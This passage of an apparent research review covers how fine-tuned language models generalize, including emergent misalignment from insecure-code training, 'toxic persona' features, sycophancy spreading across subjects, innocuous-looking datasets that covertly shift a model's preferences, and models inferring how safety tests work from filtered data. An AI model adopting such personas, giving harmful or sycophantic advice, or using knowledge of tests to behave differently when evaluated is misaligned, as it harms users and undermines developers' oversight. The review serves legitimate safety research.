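Theorists often replace the two matrices with a single one, because both versions can represent the same functions. Huang and colleagues trained both versions. Each fitted the training data perfectly, but only the two-matrix version also drew the right conclusions about the test subjects.

The difference comes from which solution gradient descent favours among the many that fit the data. With a single matrix, it favours a small Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), but with two matrices it favours a small nuclear norm, which Ma and colleagues use in their account of the reversal curse. A simplified example with two people shows why this matters. In it, x is the strength of the link from Raul to Java.

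| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| **France** | 1 | 1 |
| **Java** | 1 | x |

Training requires only the three 1s. For x between 0 and 1, the squares of the two norms are

Frobenius: x² + 3

nuclear: (x − 1)² + 4

The first is smallest at x = 0, which leaves Raul with no link to Java, and the second at x = 1, which makes his link as strong as Alice's. At x = 1 the two columns are identical, so the matrix needs to represent only one pattern. The calculation is the same whether or not living in France has anything to do with Java.

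For the full problem, Huang and colleagues prove that the expected answer beats every other by a margin of at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train and m_test are the numbers of people per pairing with and without a stated implication. With a 20/80 split, this is 0.5, half the margin required on the training statements. The margin is positive even if only one person per pairing has a stated implication, which fits the finding that four were sometimes enough for the large models.

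The proof covers a very simple network with a fixed attention pattern. It can't explain why Gemma and Qwen differ so much, since both have separate output and value matrices. But it does show that a model can appear to reason in two steps without doing so. A one-layer network can't look up France and then look up Java, so it must have linked Raul to Java directly during training.

*How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) describes a "priming" effect, in which a model that has learned a new fact applies it inappropriately in unrelated contexts.

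### The same facts in the prompt and in training

One way to predict what a model will conclude from a dataset is to put the dataset in its prompt and ask. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, to test how well the two ways of learning agree. They compared the probabilities the model gave to different answers.

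Most of the datasets used nonsense words, so that pretraining couldn't help. In one, the model learned that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and had to recognise that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on these questions, but the model with the statements in its prompt did much better. The gap was widest on the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*. The model answered reversed questions almost perfectly with every fact in its prompt, while the fine-tuned model scored close to zero.

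The gap was smaller on a dataset that described 110 categories of animals and objects under nonsense names. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, possibly because other statements in the data supported them. For example, training on the fact that eagles have wings could help a model classify them as birds, even if the data states that relation only as "birds include eagles". Both methods had trouble with categories that had only one fact in the data.

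Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite with hidden cities and functions, where fine-tuning on the data worked better than putting it in the prompt. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. A syllogism needs only two statements, which attention can easily find in a prompt, whereas identifying City 50337 means combining many noisy distances. So a model that reads a dataset in its prompt may list deductions that a model trained on it won't make, and miss patterns that the trained model will learn.

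Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a model write out what follows from the training data and adding the results to the dataset. They used one prompt to get rephrasings and reversals of each sentence. With another, they gave the model the whole dataset and had it draw conclusions that linked one document to the rest. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset consistently worked better than fine-tuning on the original, and in many cases better than putting the original in the prompt.

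This is useful for a developer who wants a model to know the consequences of new facts. But the conclusions are now in the training data, so a correct answer may no longer require out-of-context reasoning. Any mistakes in the generated statements become training data too. The experiments used only one model, so the benefit may be larger or smaller in others.

### Broad changes after narrow training

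Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the data. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. For example, it might give dangerous advice to a user who is fed up with their husband. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to respond on other subjects as if it were from the 19th century.

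A leading explanation is that the model already represents certain kinds of character, and that narrow training strengthens one of them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. The pretraining documents that activated it most strongly contained quotes from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made previously aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of replies. A search of a million web documents for the source of these features found recurring stories about villains and domination.

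This explanation is much like the steering-vector explanation of why a model trained on gambles calls itself a risk-taker. If it is right, training on insecure code activates a character that the model already associates with other bad behaviour. This is closer to association than to deduction, because the model doesn't have to infer that its developer wants it to be harmful.

#### Sports teams and political beliefs

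Results like these make sense in hindsight, but they may not have been predictable beforehand. Terry tested one reasonable prediction by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each on about 100 statements of the model's favourite sports team. The teams were from coastal US states for one copy and from the South for the other. Terry expected the first copy to become more liberal and the second more conservative, and wrote nine political questions in advance to check.

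Both models' answers changed, but mostly in the same way and in no clear political direction. Both became more supportive of gun rights and abortion. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, whereas the original model almost always answered 9.

The two models changed alike, so the teams' regional associations can't explain most of the effect. Terry suggests that training may have taught the models to express opinions, which the original model tends to avoid, or made them less coherent. Training a third copy to name favourite pizza toppings would help show whether the effect depends on sport.

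Fine-tuning on explicitly political conversations seems to have more predictable effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that the resulting shifts were weaker on questions further from the training topics, though they still affected results on a test of gender bias.

#### Problems of measurement

Some reported effects depend on details largely unrelated to the content of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost immediately. Most of this apparent effect came from differences in response length. After the researchers removed those differences, further training could repeatedly switch the models between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

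*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores change substantially when a different judge rates the same replies, and that they can reflect a general loss of capability rather than misalignment. It therefore compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. An experiment in *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the comparison is necessary. Training Qwen3-14B on insecure code raised its rate of unsafe replies from 40.8% to 45.4%, but training it on secure code instead raised the rate to 47.9%.

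### Forecasting the size of a change

Once a developer knows that a behaviour can spread, it is sometimes possible to predict how far. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then measured how often they did the same on others. The rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

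where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1). For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes and families. A developer could therefore measure how often a model gives unsafe medical advice and estimate how often it will give unsafe DIY advice.

The fit was weaker for new models. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted results for a model they had left out, the median R² (where 1 is perfect prediction) was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. The method also needs results from earlier models for each pair of subjects, so it can't reveal a behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

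Changing the learning rate or weight decay mostly moved models along the line, so these settings reduced unsafe answers on other subjects only by weakening what the model learned on the trained subject. Training only some of the layers changed the slope, β. From medical to DIY advice, β was 0.63 with only the first three layers trained and 0.37 with only the last three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behaviour spread to new subjects almost in full.

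Wang, Xu and colleagues tried to predict changes before any training. They ran the training examples through the original model, averaged the hidden states at the last token of each example, and added this average to the model's hidden states while it answered test questions:

new state = old state + α × average state of the training data

The study used datasets that change a model's preferences even though neither people nor other models can detect anything suspicious in the text. Some earlier datasets of this kind contained only number sequences generated by another model. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite.

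| Item | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction in three cases, but it badly underestimated the change for Reagan and was completely wrong about New York. The predictions are also the best from a range of values of α, so a developer who didn't know the outcome might do worse. Still, a warning that a harmless-looking dataset will make a model favour Reagan is valuable, even if the estimated size of the change is inaccurate.

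The same data can also affect two versions of a model differently. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 on hidden functions, hidden cities and insecure code. The ability to name the function or city appeared and disappeared from one checkpoint to the next, though scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. The insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

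Similar swings appeared when the evidence was in the prompt. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, the 32-billion-parameter model identified Hitler about 90% of the time when given about 100 unremarkable facts about his life, such as his dog's name. But its accuracy on questions that took a further step, such as naming Hitler's doctor, varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints, so a test on one checkpoint is weak evidence about the next.

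The model's representations before fine-tuning seem to matter as well as the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

### What models learn about themselves

Berglund and colleagues' chatbot experiments showed that a model can sometimes act on a description of itself that appears only in its training data. Ordinary pretraining data contain many descriptions of AI systems, including fiction about dangerous ones and research on how developers test them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this text affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant.

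They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most of this text. For another, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations. For a third, they added the same proportion of documents in which AI systems behaved well in such situations. Each test question described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned one.

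| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions related to the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence for an effect is much stronger for the aligned examples than for the misaligned ones. A model with no preference would choose the misaligned action half the time, so both 45% and 51% are close to indifference. The added documents described situations like those in the first set of questions, with nearly 3,000 documents per question, so the first column partly measures direct teaching. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the second set. On that set, the aligned examples reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, which shows that the model applied them more widely, while the misaligned examples had no effect.

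The benefit lasted through later training for safety and helpfulness. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model whose pretraining data included aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model whose pretraining data included misaligned examples also did better than the model trained on ordinary text after the later training, so bad examples in pretraining don't necessarily make the final model worse.

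These results show that a model can learn from text how an AI assistant is likely to behave. Doing so takes less inference than working out from scattered documents that a particular conversation is a safety test, because the questions said that the model was an AI and the added documents described what AIs do.

### What remains after deleting a statement

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data, but the model may still infer it from the data that remains, much as GPT-3.5 inferred the identity of City 50337 from its distances to other cities. For example, a model may learn how a safety test works from related code and research papers, even if developers delete every description of the test.

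The clearest evidence that models can learn indirectly what deleted text would have taught them comes from grammar. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studied 15 grammatical phenomena that models can learn without direct examples. For each one, the researchers set aside the direct examples and found the 60,000 remaining sentences that appeared to influence the model most. Retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without a matched random group, for all 15 phenomena and all five reference models.

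For facts, the evidence is less clear. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained an English model further on Persian text after deleting sentences that named both the subject and the object of a fact. The model could still learn some of the facts, but Oji and colleagues suspect that it inferred them from the rest of the document. The sentence "he died in Princeton" can reveal where Einstein died if the previous sentence names him. When they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject, the model could answer few of the questions in Persian, even though it had learned the facts in English.

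*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) retrained models on edited data and found that existing ways of identifying relevant documents don't fully explain which questions a model can answer. The model may infer the unexplained answers, but they could also be lucky guesses or come from documents that the search missed. Methods that estimate each training example's influence only partly solve this problem. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found that the examples these methods select are relevant on average but don't always contain the fact or grammatical form in question.

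Filtering can also fail because it leaves direct statements behind. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models can learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either miss these passages or discard a lot of useful text. But filtering can still work well, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), where removing documents related to biological threats left a model that appeared to be genuinely ignorant of the subject.

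The results on two-hop questions give some reason to doubt that models will reconstruct much of what a filter removes without writing out intermediate steps. Llama could not combine two invented facts it had learned separately, and small transformers usually needed practice with the second fact to do so. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which has far better recall and was given filler tokens, got 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions right but only 34% of the three-hop ones. A dangerous procedure that requires many facts in the right order should be much harder to reconstruct.

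This is less reassuring when the model can write out its steps. Doing so greatly raised GPT-4o's score on SOCRATES, so a model that can't combine the remaining facts silently may still combine them in writing. Anyone testing a filter should therefore let the model reason in writing when asking it for the deleted conclusions. The limits on two-hop deduction also offer little protection against conclusions that a model forms from many examples during training.

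Written reasoning is useful evidence about long deductions, which are still difficult for models without it, but it may not reveal beliefs or habits that come from training. When Terry asked the fine-tuned models to explain their most extreme political ratings, some replies defended the rating, some said it should have been the opposite, and others were nonsense. None of these replies can show why training on sports teams had changed the ratings.
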